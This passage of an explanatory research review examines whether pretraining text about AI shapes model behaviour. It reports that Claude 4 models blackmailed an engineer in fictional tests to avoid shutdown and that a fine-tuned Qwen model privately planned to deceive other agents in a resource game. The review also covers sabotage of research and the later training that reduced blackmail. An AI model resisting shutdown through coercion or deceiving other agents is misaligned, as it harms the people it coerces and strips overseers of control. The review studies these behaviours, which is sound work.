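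Models that saw the comments from the start chose fewer risky actions in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. Models that saw them only at the end of pretraining didn't improve on this test, though they did resist attempts to make them answer harmful requests. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger model also trained on five times as much text, so either its size or the extra text could explain the increase. The benefits shrank when the fine-tuning conversations didn't match the character. Because the comments are examples of an assistant's own voice, not stories about AI, these results are evidence that assistants inherit characters from pretraining, but not evidence that they learned to resist shutdown from fiction.

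Anthropic has since reached a similar conclusion about its commercial Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Claude Why* that the safety training had not covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. One sign of this is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test, about sabotaging research, when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

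Anthropic researchers then trained models on documents about Claude's written principles and on invented stories about AIs that behave admirably. The combined training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The result supports the link between fiction and behaviour, but it comes from the same company as the original finding. It also doesn't show that science fiction caused the blackmail, because new stories could correct a habit that came from somewhere else.

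**Is "imitation" the right word?** In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed what a model reads about people rather than about AI. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on documents about how people use chatbots. One copy's documents described most users as trying to exploit others, while another's described most users as trying to help others.

The copy that had read about exploitative users saw bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, against at most 2% for the other models. In a game where five AI agents share a limited resource, adding one such copy to four ordinary ones led all 15 groups to use up the resource. In every run, the copy privately planned to mislead the others. The documents were about users, and their effects on the model's beliefs remained when the researchers suppressed descriptions of how assistants behave. Training on Tice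 and colleagues' documents about misaligned AI produced a different pattern of beliefs and behaviour.

A model can therefore pick up beliefs from a text and act on them in ways the text doesn't describe. Anthropic contrasted imitation with planning, and this result doesn't fit neatly into either. The deceptive agent wasn't copying a scene it had read, but the documents had changed how it planned.

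These experiments confirm a weaker version of Anthropic's reading. Text about AI changes what models say an AI would do, especially in situations like those in the text, but the effect may fade with heavier training. None of the experiments shows that the shutdown answer was imitation rather than planning, because training on text about AIs that resist shutdown could teach a model a goal as well as a way of speaking. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could give them Anthropic's queries about shutdown and paperclips. If Anthropic is right, the model trained on almost no text about AI should rarely answer them as Anthropic's model did.

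### Which layers carry the most useful influence

Anthropic found that the middle layers picked out the texts with the most abstract connection to the query. Outside researchers have studied which layers give the most useful scores rather than which find the most abstract connections. Their aim is to save time and memory by using only a few layers.

The usual advice had been to score training examples using the first layer, which turns tokens into vectors. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested this on eight standard language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They added errors to the training data, fine-tuned a model on it, and scored every example using one group of layers at a time. Then they removed the 30% with the lowest scores, fine-tuned again and measured accuracy. Accuracy should improve most when the scores come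 from the layers that best identify bad examples.

| Model | Layers, numbered from 0 | Layers that worked best |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 0 to 23 | 18 to 23 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0 to 15 | None did better than removing examples at random |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0 to 27 | 0 to 13 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0 to 31 | 8 to 15, closely followed by 0 to 7 |

These results are for scores averaged over the layers in each group. In the two larger models, the best layers were in the first half, so calling them "middle" layers is only roughly right. RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words, did best with its last layers.

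The ranking of layers also depends on how the scores are combined. When researchers average them, one layer with very large scores can outweigh all the others. Vitel and Chhabra also tried a voting system, in which each layer and each test example gives k votes to the training example with the lowest score, k − 1 votes to the next lowest, and so on. In Mistral, voting moved the final classification layer, which had looked nearly useless with averaging, from 12th place to 1st for one influence method. Part of the apparent difference between layers may therefore come from how the scores are combined.

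*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) found a clearer peak in the middle layers. The researchers chose fine-tuning examples using gradients from one layer at a time, trying every third layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested the resulting models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Layers around layer 15 of 32 worked best. The researchers suggest that the early layers deal more with words and grammar and the late ones with the form of the output, which is close to Anthropic's description. They consider this explanation plausible but didn't test it.

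This evidence is compatible with Anthropic's finding but addresses a different question. A layer can be useful for detecting wrong labels without being sensitive to themes. Both studies also cover fine-tuning, while Anthropic's covers pretraining, and Vitel and Chhabra computed influence mainly through attention layers, which Anthropic left out.

Outsiders could also test the finding on layers directly, without searching the corpus, by writing their own training texts, as Grosse and colleagues did to study word order. For the shutdown query, they could write one text that repeats its phrases in an unrelated setting, such as a notice that a shop would "like to continue" trading "as long as possible". A second text could share only the theme, such as a story about a lighthouse keeper who begs not to be replaced. They would then compute the influence of both texts through each layer of an open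 model. If Anthropic is right, the story's influence relative to the notice's should be greatest in the middle layers. With about 50 such pairs, the test would need only 100 training gradients, plus a sample of the model's training text to estimate the curvature.
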